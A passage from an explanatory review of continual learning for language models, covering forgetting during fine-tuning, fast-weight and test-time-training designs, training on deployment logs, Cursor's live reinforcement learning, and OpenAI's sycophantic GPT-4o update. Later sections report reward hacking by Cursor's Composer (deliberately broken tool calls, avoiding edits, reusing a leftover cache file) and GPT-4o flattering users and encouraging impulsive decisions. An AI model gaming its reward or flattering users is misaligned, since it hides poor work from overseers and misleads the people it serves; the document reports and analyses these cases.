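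*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces the damage to individual tokens. Suppose a model gives "therefore" a very high probability as the next word, but the training example has "so". Training then makes a large change to weights that the model also uses elsewhere. Such "confident conflicts" are common in ordinary fine-tuning data and rare in a model's own outputs. When training skipped these tokens, forgetting almost disappeared. But skipping them could also prevent useful learning, because a changed fact produces the same kind of conflict. For example, if a model strongly predicts last year's price, training would skip the token that gives the new one.

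Self-distillation may work well because the teacher's predictions differ from the student's in only a few places. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) analyzes a simplified case in which reasoning is a path through a network of steps. The teacher's hint changes the probabilities only at the step where the student made a mistake. Ordinary fine-tuning isn't limited in this way and can overwrite steps that were already correct.

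### How much depends on the learning rate

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, November 2026) argues that much of the reported advantage of on-policy training comes from how researchers choose their settings. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had tried several learning rates and kept whichever scored best on the new task. Joshi and colleagues repeated the tool-use experiment and found another setting for ordinary fine-tuning, with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, that scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on the older abilities.

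They then chose settings for both methods by adding the change on the new task to the change on nine categories of older abilities.

| New task | Ordinary fine-tuning: gain / loss | SDFT: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.7 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Bar exam questions | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

SDFT and ordinary fine-tuning perform similarly on two of the three tasks, but SDFT has a clear advantage on the third, the bar exam questions. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most three points on older abilities, SDFT gained 18.5 points on those questions and ordinary fine-tuning gained 7.3. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates.

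These results weaken the claim that learning without forgetting requires on-policy training, but they could still fit the KL explanation, since smaller steps probably keep a model's outputs closer to the original's. Careful tuning also takes extra work, because the developer has to test old abilities at each setting. Joshi and colleagues propose a search that reduces the number of settings from 21 to four per task. It still requires tests of the abilities the developer wants to keep, and nobody has tests for everything a large model can do.

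### Lost knowledge and hidden knowledge

A model that fails an old test after new training may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge but fail to use it. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) calls the second case "spurious forgetting". It describes performance as the sum of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. When the researchers kept the model's bottom layers fixed while training on a series of tasks, accuracy rose from 11% to 44%, compared with at most 22% for other methods.

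The most direct evidence for hidden knowledge is that it can come back without being taught again. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites studies in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, restored abilities that seemed lost. A few examples can't contain everything the model seemed to have forgotten, so most of it must still have been in the weights.

The pattern of losses also suggests this. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the decline was on tests where a model has to write something, such as code, a solution to a math problem or a refusal of a harmful request. Scores on multiple-choice tests were fairly stable. The SDFT paper reports similar results for ordinary fine-tuning on chemistry questions. The model's score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 35.3, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only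 from 71.7 to 64.6. However, writing a program may require more intact knowledge than picking an answer from a list. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same abilities in both formats to find out.

Marek and colleagues also found evidence of real loss. They trained a small model on English and Spanish until it had almost no capacity left, then trained it further on Spanish. Even with self-generated replay, the model could learn more only by overwriting what it already knew. The same would happen in the two-weight model if task B needed w₂ = 1 as well as w₁ = 0, because no pair of weights would satisfy both tasks and replay could produce only a compromise.

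## Networks that rewrite part of themselves while reading

Developers run all of this training separately from the model's normal use. Some researchers instead build the learning into the network, so that it changes a small set of its own weights, called fast weights, as it reads. The other weights, called slow weights, stay fixed after training. The idea dates from the 1980s, and a version that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1992 inspired many current designs. Much of the recent interest in fast weights comes from their fixed size, since a KV cache grows as the model reads more.

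### One update, worked through

In the simplest design, the fast weights form a matrix W, a table of numbers that acts as a memory. For each token, the slow weights produce a key k and a value v, as they do in attention. Multiplying W by a key gives the value that the memory associates with it. To store a new association, the network computes

W′ = W − η(Wk − v)kᵀ

Wk is the memory's current output for the key, so Wk − v is its error. The learning rate η sets how much of the error to correct, and kᵀ, the key written as a row, directs the correction to the parts of W that this key uses. The formula, known as the delta rule, is one step of ordinary training on the loss ½‖Wk − v‖², so in this sense the network trains while it reads.

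Suppose the accounts agent reads that the supplier Harlow expects payment within 30 days. Let Harlow's key be (1, 0), its value 30, and η = 1. The value is a single number, so W has one row, which starts at (0, 0). The memory returns 0 for this key, so the error is −30 and W becomes (30, 0).

Another supplier, Harrow, allows 60 days. The names are similar, so suppose the keys are too, and Harrow's is (0.8, 0.6). For Harrow, the memory returns 0.8 × 30 = 24, which is 36 too low, so the update adds 36 × (0.8, 0.6) to W.

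| Last thing read | W | Answer for Harlow (should be 30) | Answer for Harrow (should be 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Harlow's terms | (30, 0) | 30 | 24 |
| Harrow's terms | (58.8, 21.6) | 58.8 | 60 |

The memory now returns the right terms for Harrow but badly wrong ones for Harlow, which is another case of catastrophic forgetting, this time within a single document. The answer for Harlow moved by 28.8, which is the correction (36) times the overlap between the two keys (1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8). If Harrow's key had been (0, 1), the keys would not have overlapped and Harlow's terms would not have changed. Setting W to (30, 60) would give the right answer for both suppliers, but the rule doesn't produce this value because it uses only the newest token.

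Training can make the slow weights produce more distinct keys, but at most d keys of length d can be completely free of overlap. Attention avoids this problem by storing Harlow's exact terms separately from Harrow's in its cache, but the cache grows with the text. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, W contains 16,384 numbers, the same as a cache of 64 tokens, so W has to compress any longer text.

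An older rule, linear attention (W′ = W + vkᵀ), adds each value without first subtracting the one the memory currently returns. If Harlow changed its terms from 30 days to 45, linear attention would return 75 and the delta rule would return 45.

### Test-time training layers

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, replaced the matrix with a small model, either linear or a two-layer network, that takes a training step as each token arrives. Ordinary pretraining, the "outer loop", trains the slow weights to produce keys and values that are useful to memorize.

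Each step depends on the previous one, so a graphics processor can't run the steps in parallel. Sun and colleagues therefore calculated the corrections for each batch of 16 tokens from the same starting weights. With smaller batches, the model predicted text better but ran more slowly.

The researchers trained models with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights and compared them with a transformer and with Mamba, a network that compresses everything it reads into a state of fixed size. With 8,000 tokens of context, the new models predicted text about as well as Mamba. Their predictions, like the transformer's, kept improving with up to 32,000 tokens of context, while Mamba's stopped improving after 16,000. The two-layer version looked more promising for long texts, but moving its larger memory in and out of the processor slowed it down.

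### Titans

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, a design from Google, changed what the memory keeps. They treat the gradient, which determines the size of the training step, as a measure of surprise. After a surprising event, the details that follow may be predictable enough to cause only tiny updates, although a person would remember the whole episode. Titans therefore carries some surprise forward:

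Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Here M is the memory, ∇ℓ is the gradient for the newest token xₜ, and Sₜ is the change to the memory. The network sets ηₜ and θₜ for each token, so it can drop the earlier surprise when the subject changes. Another term gradually shrinks old contents to make room. The formula only loosely resembles human memory, because the carried-over part repeats the change that the surprising token caused and doesn't record the later details more strongly.

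Titans combines this memory with attention over a limited window. The paper reports that the design can handle contexts of over two million tokens and finds hidden items in long texts more accurately than the baselines. *Titans Revisited* (2025), which reimplements the design, says the results were hard to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several choices unspecified.

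### Nested Learning and Hope

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) argues that the parts of a transformer learn at only two speeds. Attention takes in every token immediately, while the feedforward layers, which store much of the knowledge from pretraining, never change afterwards. The paper compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new ones.

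The Hope model adds intermediate update speeds. It has a chain of feedforward blocks, each of which accumulates updates and applies them after a set number of tokens. One block might change every 512 tokens and another every 2,000, so a slower block may still hold information that a faster one has overwritten. Hope also contains a version of the Titans memory in which the parts that produce keys, values and learning rates change during reading too.

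The first two rows of the table compare models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. The other rows give the percentage of hidden items that models found in texts of 16,000 tokens.

| Test | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 17.9 | 15.6 | 14.4 |
| Average on eight short language and reasoning tests | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
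| Find a passcode | 79.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Find a number | 94.2 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| Find a long random identifier | 40.8 | 21.2 | 24.8 |
| Find the right one of several labeled items | 61.4 | 8.2 | 14.8 |

Hope predicted text better than the transformer but was much worse at finding most kinds of exact detail. The same researcher led the work on both Titans and Hope, so these figures are not an independent check on either. The blocks with different speeds seem to explain only a small part of Hope's lead, since removing them lowered its average score on reasoning tests from 58.1 to 57.3.

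The evidence on continual learning comes from Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights. Behrouz and colleagues gave the models' existing feedforward blocks different update speeds and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. In one test, the models sorted customer queries into categories that arrived over time. They did better than models using EWC and better than Llama models that had the same extra training but relied on ordinary in-context learning.

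In another test, the models learned to translate from Manchu and Kalamang. When they learned one language after the other, the in-context baseline lost almost all its gains. A version of Hope with three added levels of memory nearly matched the scores the baseline had reached when learning each language separately. This directly tests whether new learning overwrites old learning, though only with two languages.

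### End-to-end test-time training

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, dropped the separate task of matching keys to values. After every 1,000 tokens, their model trains for one step on predicting the text it has just read. This step changes one feedforward layer in each block in the last quarter of the network. A second feedforward layer in each of these blocks stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining. Attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens.

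In a small experiment, this barely helped a model whose earlier training had not prepared it for such updates. Tandon and colleagues therefore include the updates in pretraining. For each training text of T tokens, the model updates itself as it reads, and the outer loop adjusts the starting weights W₀ to reduce

L(W₀) = (1/T) Σ ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

where ℓₜ is the loss on token t and Wₜ₋₁ is the state of the weights by then. Ordinary training reduces the average of ℓₜ(W₀) instead, as if the weights would never change. The outer loop has to work out how W₀ affects every later update, which made training 3.4 times slower than for a standard transformer at 8,000 tokens, the length used for pretraining.

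The largest models had 3 billion weights and were trained on 164 billion tokens. At context lengths up to 128,000 tokens, the new design predicted the text of books slightly better than a transformer with full attention. It also processed a 128,000-token prompt 2.7 times as fast as the transformer. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, which adds forgetting to the delta rule, did worse relative to the transformer as texts got longer.

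Most of the model's advantage over full attention came from early in each text, and some appeared in the first 1,000 tokens, before the model had updated anything. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights only have to suit the current stretch of text, since later updates will prepare the model for the rest. Near the end of the context, the two designs performed almost equally. That is still a good result for a model that can look back at only 8,000 tokens, but it doesn't show that the model has a better memory.

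In a test of exact recall, the models had to find a passcode hidden in a long text.

| Length of text | Share inside the 8,000-token window | End-to-end training | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16K | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32K | 25% | 24% | 100% |
| 64K | 13% | 13% | 100% |
| 128K | 6% | 6% | 99% |

The model's success rate is almost the same as the share of the text inside its attention window. If the passcodes were spread evenly through the texts, it found nearly all of those in the window and almost none of the others, so the fast weights added almost nothing. Tandon and colleagues accept this limit and explain that compression leaves out details that seem irrelevant. Those details could easily include an invoice number that someone later asks for.

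They also tested a close relative of Titans. It found the passcode in 43% of the 16,000-token texts, whereas *Nested Learning* reports 100% for Titans. The two studies trained their models differently, so it is hard to tell how well this kind of memory generally recalls details.

### In-place test-time training

All these designs except the adapted Llama models require training a new network from scratch. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, instead turn part of an existing model into fast weights. They leave attention as it is and update the last matrix in some of the feedforward layers:

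W′ = W + ηV̂ᵀZ

Z contains the keys for a chunk of 512 to 1,024 tokens, and V̂ contains the values. In most earlier designs, a token's value came from that same token, so a memory of the text "Harlow 30" would link Harlow to Harlow. Feng and colleagues build the value from the tokens that follow, so their memory links Harlow to 30, which the model will need to predict the next time Harlow appears.

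Like linear attention, this rule adds new values without removing old ones, so it has no direct way to replace an outdated fact. Its advantage is speed, because each chunk's addition to W doesn't depend on the others and a server can calculate them all in parallel.

Feng and colleagues trained each model further, with and without the method, and tested both versions on RULER, a set of long-text tasks. The training used about 35 billion tokens for Qwen3-4B.

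| Model | Length of text | Without fast weights | With fast weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4K | 96.6 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64K | 74.3 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 128K | 74.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 256K | 41.7 | 43.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64K | 81.6 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64K | 67.9 | 70.6 |

The gains from fast weights are modest. For Qwen3-4B, the advantage was largest at 64,000 tokens and half as large beyond that, although the paper describes it as widening as texts get longer. Qwen3-14B gained much more from YaRN, a simpler technique that rescales how a model represents token positions. YaRN raised its score at 64,000 tokens from 67.9 to 81.3, and fast weights then added only 1.2 points.

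Other researchers are already modifying the method. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) changes the values that the memory learns, and *Select-TTT* (2026) makes the updates selective.

### Cartridges

If many sessions need the same long text, such as a bank's policy manual, a developer can compress it in advance. *Cartridges* (2025) trains a small KV cache to replace the text, without changing the model's weights. A model first writes questions about the text, a process called self-study. Training then adjusts the cache until the model answers much as it would with the full text in context.

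The questions determine what the cache retains. Some self-study prompts call for a precise detail, such as a name or a date, that isn't common knowledge. Others call for a question that combines a fact from the text with one from outside it. For example, if the text lists the companies a firm bought this year, the question might be when those companies were founded.

With Llama 3.1 70B, the cache for a 500,000-token manual would take about 164 GB of memory, while a trained cache the size of 5,000 tokens would take 1.6 GB. Behrouz and colleagues describe the results of Cartridges as promising and sometimes better than keeping the full text in context. They left Cartridges out of their comparisons because Hope uses more memory and the two methods need very different amounts of computation.

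A cartridge is a file, so a harness can load it in any later session. In this way it is more like stored notes than fast weights. But it contains only what was in the text, and if the bank changes its policies, someone has to train the cartridge again.

### When the sequence ends

The largest model in these fast-weight experiments, Qwen3-14B, is small by current standards. Tandon and colleagues note that Gated DeltaNet, one of the simpler related methods, was tested at large scale in the Kimi Linear model. Several leading developers don't publish their designs, so their models may use something similar.

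A larger model would not by itself make the learning last. Feng and colleagues reset the fast weights to their pretrained values at the end of each document, so that nothing carries over to the next one. *Nested Learning* notes more generally that what a model learns through test-time training is lost once the context is gone. By Tuesday, an agent built this way would still have forgotten the rule about second signatures that it learned on Monday.

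A harness could save the fast weights overnight. Tandon and colleagues' 760-million-weight model has 88 million of them, which take up 176 MB per user at two bytes each. A written note about the signature takes less than 100 bytes. If the company dropped the rule, nobody could find it in the saved weights and delete it, and a new release with different slow weights probably couldn't use them. The outer loop also prepares a model for updates over one text of limited length, so months of updates could move the fast weights far from any values they had in training.

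Some evidence from robotics suggests that keeping the changes can help. Tandon and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot kept training on video of its own workstation and improved much more when it did not reset its weights. However, a camera pointed at one workstation shows nearly the same scene all day, while an office agent's tasks vary much more.

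## Training on what happens in deployment

Saved fast weights would help only the user whose sessions produced them. A developer can instead pool the records of many users' sessions, train the model on them and give everyone the result. In the formula (θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e), e is then a large batch of logged work, and U is this loop:

```
repeat:
    logs   = collect(users, model)        # messages, tool calls, results
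    signal = judge(logs)                  # what worked, what should change
    new    = train(model, logs, signal)   # update the weights
    if passes(new, tests):                # check for lost abilities
        model = new                       # redeploy
```

Developers already train and test models before a release. Judging an agent's actions in deployment is harder, because logs record the actions but seldom whether they were right.

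### Reading a signal from the log

A benchmark task ends with a score. In deployment, the closest substitute is what happens after the agent acts, such as a user's reply or an error message. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system that trains agents while people use them, splits this feedback into an evaluative part (whether the action worked) and a directive part (what should change).

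| What happens next | Evaluative part | Directive part |
|---|---|---|
| "Thanks, looks good" | Good | None |
| The user asks the same thing again | Bad | None |
| A test passes | Good | None |
| "You should have checked the file first" | Bad | Check the file before answering |
| An error message names a faulty line | Bad | Correct that line |

A separate judge model reads each action and what followed. It scores the action several times as +1, −1 or 0, and the majority score becomes the reward. If the reaction contains a useful correction, the judge also condenses it into a short hint. The agent's own model, with the hint added to its context, then acts as the teacher in a form of self-distillation. The hint can guide every token, but only some turns produce one, so Wang and colleagues also train on the reward, which is a single number but covers every turn the judge scores. Their model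 adapted to simulated users' preferences in about ten sessions, faster than methods based on memory or saved skills.

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a much simpler signal, the wording of the user's next message, to update a profile of the user without changing the model's weights. Words like "incorrect" or "redo" count as −1, and words like "thanks" count for up to +1. The method reduces the score if the message seems unrelated to what came before, since the user may have changed the subject.

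Other researchers have trained models on real conversations. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) shows the model a user's follow-up message, checks how this changes the probabilities of the tokens in its earlier answer, and trains the model toward the changed probabilities. Training this way on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, improved scores on standard instruction-following tests without lowering other scores. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to users' conversations. It also used fixed data, and leaves releasing the updated model to users and training on their new conversations to later work.

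### One attempt, a late result and many possible causes

Even with a good judge, GRPO is hard to apply to deployment because it compares several attempts at the same task, and a real situation usually happens only once. An agent that has paid a supplier, for example, can't pay the same invoice fifteen more times to see which way works best. Developers can build simulations that allow repeated attempts, but Jackson and colleagues point out that simulating a programmer is much harder than simulating the programmer's computer.

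Results can also arrive late. Cursor's coding model Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. The team expects feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because the user will be judging a finished piece of work. If the accounts agent enters a wrong tax code, the mistake might go unnoticed until next year's audit. By then the developer may have replaced the model that made it, so training on the record would no longer be on-policy.

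It is also often unclear which action caused the result. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls, one of them to a tool that doesn't exist, and still finishes the job. A reward for success makes all 200 calls more likely, including the bad one. Training can correct this only if runs with the bad call succeed less often than runs without it. If the success rates are 68% and 70%, it takes more than 4,000 runs of each kind to detect the difference with reasonable confidence.

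Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to correct a mistake when its location in a run is known. Training inserts a hint at that point. For example, if the model called a tool that doesn't exist, the hint could list the available tools. The hint makes the wrong call less likely. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint toward its probabilities with the hint, but only for that turn. The rest of the run keeps its ordinary reward.

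### Online Experiential Learning

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, OEL, in which the model writes notes on its experience and the notes are then trained into its weights. A note can cover a whole kind of task, whereas a hint corrects only one turn. Dong, Ye and colleagues tested OEL on two small games without telling the model the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid of nine squares, two of which are holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target in a 6 × 6 grid. After each move, the game describes the result in words, for example that the player hit a wall.

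In each round, the deployed model plays and the developer's server receives the logs. The model reads 15 to 50 of them, and after each one it adds its guesses about the rules and good strategies to a set of notes. It does this ten times, producing ten sets of notes.

The server also receives logs of other games and cuts them off just before each of the model's moves. Training uses these unfinished games and two copies of the model. The student sees only the game so far and writes its next move. The teacher, a frozen copy from the start of the round, sees the same game and one set of notes, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer. Training reduces

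loss = average over tokens of KL(student without notes ‖ teacher with notes)

so the student learns to play as if it had the notes. The developer then deploys the student and the next round begins. The method needs no reward, and the server never has to run the game. This second property would matter in business use, since a developer usually has no access to its customers' systems.

To see what the loss does, suppose one of the accounts agent's notes says to check who has to approve an invoice before sending it. Without the note, the model sends the invoice immediately with probability 0.9 and checks first with probability 0.1. With the note, the probabilities are reversed. The KL divergence is

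0.9 · log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.9) = 1.76

If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence falls to 0.04. The model now usually checks first, even in a session that doesn't load the note.

The training step comes from earlier work by the same group at Microsoft, *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026). That paper also used the step on math problems, with notes the model wrote about its own solutions without seeing the right answers. The table gives success rates from both papers.

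| Task and model | Source of the notes | No notes | Notes in context | After training, without notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | Itself | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | Raw logs instead of notes | 7.5% | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | Itself | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 7.3% | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| Math, Qwen3-8B | Itself | 75.0% | 77.6% | 79.7% |

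Training on notes worked better than keeping them in the context. Dong and colleagues suggest that the student generalizes from the notes because it practices on many positions they never covered. On Frozen Lake, the reason may be simpler. If the start and goal are in opposite corners, as in the game's original instructions, only 21 arrangements of two holes are possible. The 128 test boards must then include many repeats, and the student probably saw most of them in training.

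The smaller model learned more from its own notes than from those of a larger one, perhaps because the larger model's strategies were too hard for it. But in the simulated bank, Mistral Large did best with notes from the stronger Claude Sonnet 5. Those notes were mostly instructions to take the action the bank's rules required, and a weaker model can follow these more easily than a strategy.

Nobody checks the notes before training, and they can be wrong. The paper prints four that Qwen3-4B wrote about Sokoban. They describe the box as an obstacle and direct the player to walk to the target, but omit that the player has to push the box there. Some of their advice is still useful, such as checking each move against the current board, which may explain why notes like these raised the success rate.

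Ye and colleagues got better results by testing candidate notes on problems with known answers and keeping the best. The trained model scored 80.9% on math instead of 79.7%, and 38.3% on their version of Frozen Lake instead of 26.5%. Real work rarely comes with the scores needed to select notes this way.

Repeating the loop helped in Frozen Lake, where models of three sizes improved again in a second round. By the third round, the smallest model's answers were about 30% shorter than at the start. Success in each round leveled off as notes filled the context, and training then freed that space for new notes. The model also kept nearly all its ability to follow instructions, whereas training on the teacher's outputs reduced that ability. However, the games are tiny, and the trained models in the table lose most of them.

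### CLaaS

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", tested a loop in which the agent meets each situation only once. The agent, running on Qwen3-8B, has to follow several complicated rules during a conversation in which another model tries to persuade it to break them. This attacker adapts as the agent improves. Before any learning, the attacker lowered the agent's success rate from 54.3% to 27.2%.

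One graphics processor runs the agent while another trains a LoRA adapter, so users never wait for training. After each conversation, a checking program scores the result, and the record of the conversation goes into a replay buffer, a store of recent experience. The second processor repeatedly trains on random samples from this buffer and sends the updated adapter to the running agent.

Reusing records gets more out of each conversation, but an older version of the model produced them. For each stored token, training therefore calculates

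ρ = (probability under the current model) / (probability under the model that wrote it)

and uses ρ to adjust the token's influence, within limits. If the current model is half as likely to write the token, its influence is halved. This correction works only up to a point. With REINFORCE++, a standard reinforcement learning method, results improved as records stayed in the buffer for up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50.

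The agent went through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. After each group, the researchers tested it on all five. "Forgetting" is the drop in its success on a group from its best level to its level at the end.

| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Success on all groups at the end | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2% | – |
| Earlier examples in context | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 |
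| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 43.9% | 8.3 |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% | 5.4 |
| Self-distillation from text feedback | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 |

The most useful comparison is on groups the agent hadn't seen, where self-distillation succeeded more than twice as often as in-context learning. The higher final figure of 75.2% partly reflects practice on the same scenarios, because the agent had trained on every group by then. The forgetting scores are less reliable. They are calculated by subtracting the last result from the best of several, which gives a positive number even if results vary only by chance. With 20 scenarios in a group, much of the 8.9 points of forgetting for in-context learning may be noise.

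Mirtaheri and colleagues had found nearly the opposite, with most of the improvement coming from the context. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. Mirtaheri's agents needed facts about a database or codebase, which they could copy from earlier attempts, while Fallah's agent had to resist persuasion, and examples of past attacks didn't help it do that. Fallah and colleagues also tested only one small model on one kind of task, with a program that could always tell whether the agent had broken a rule.

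### A model that writes its own training data

OEL and CLaaS train on logs of the model's own actions. A deployed model also comes across documents it could learn from, but training directly on a document often teaches it very little. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which the model first rewrites the material and learns from experience which kinds of rewriting work.

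Given a passage, the model writes several "self-edits", here lists of statements that follow from the passage. A temporary copy of the model trains on each list through a LoRA adapter and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The original model then trains to produce more self-edits like the one that improved its copy most, so it is rewarded for writing text that is useful as training data.

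The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on such questions after it trained on one passage, and after it trained on 200 passages together.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the untrained model's own list | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

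After two rounds of training, a small model's lists were as useful as those of a much larger one. In another test, on abstract picture puzzles, the self-edit chose how to vary the examples and which training settings to use. These self-edits led to the right answer in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before SEAL training. The researchers tested only eight puzzles, all chosen because a hand-made configuration could solve them.

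SEAL takes a lot of compute because each self-edit requires training and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round of 50 passages with five self-edits each takes two to three hours if the copies run one after another. SEAL also needs questions with known answers, which office documents don't come with. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions too, though its questions might then miss whatever it had misunderstood. When they applied self-edits one after another, accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, including its harness, but that both studies limited self-edits to training data and settings.

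### Live reinforcement learning at Cursor

Cursor has published the most detailed account of a live loop in a commercial product. Its first was for Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

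0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. It learns when not to make one, so it doesn't need a separate filter.

To raise the average reward J, training follows the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = average of [∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's suggestion or its choice to show nothing, and R is the reward. The formula makes rewarded actions more likely and penalized ones less likely. The average has to be over the current model's actions, so Cursor needs new user reactions after each update. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

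The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If people used Tab as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The benefit was fewer interruptions; if the old acceptance rate was 25%, for example, rejected suggestions fell by 28%.

Composer, which carries out whole programming tasks, has a less direct signal and a longer cycle of about five hours. Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. Edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, but they were measured on real work. The post doesn't include the length of the comparison or the uncertainty in the figures.

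Composer also learned ways to get a better reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor's training originally discarded examples with broken tool calls. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

In another case, part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, so it avoided risky edits by asking the user questions. Tab's reward deliberately encourages similar caution, but a coding agent that never risks an edit is useless. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

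Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in live use because real users complain, whereas in a simulation the tricks only produce a higher score. Cursor gives an example from simulated tasks in which Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a deleted feature and recovered part of the original from a leftover cache file. The argument holds for behavior that users dislike, but not for behavior that they like at the time and that serves them badly.

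### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

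The update was one of a series of occasional releases, so the loop was much slower than Cursor's. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning for these releases combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably increased the shift toward sycophancy because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

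OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. An invented example shows how they could still do harm together. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w, the flattering answer wins when

0.6 + 0.9w > 0.8 + 0.5w, which means w > 0.5

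If w starts at 0 and two changes each add 0.3, either change alone would leave the candid answer ahead, but both together would raise w to 0.6 and put the flattering answer ahead.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to decide the launch measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. This trial was a poor check on the reward because both relied partly on users' approval. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway based on the users' reactions.

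The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but its post reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI made a more limited criticism in its first statement, reproduced in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records how an answer felt on first reading. A user who gives a thumbs-up to the model's advice to quit a job may regret quitting months later, but the rating stays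 in the data.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some users try updates early, and block launches over behavior problems even when the metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing by experts. People need time to notice that a model feels slightly off, so such testing would be hard to fit into a five-hour cycle like Cursor's.

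## Putting new facts into the weights, and releasing updated models

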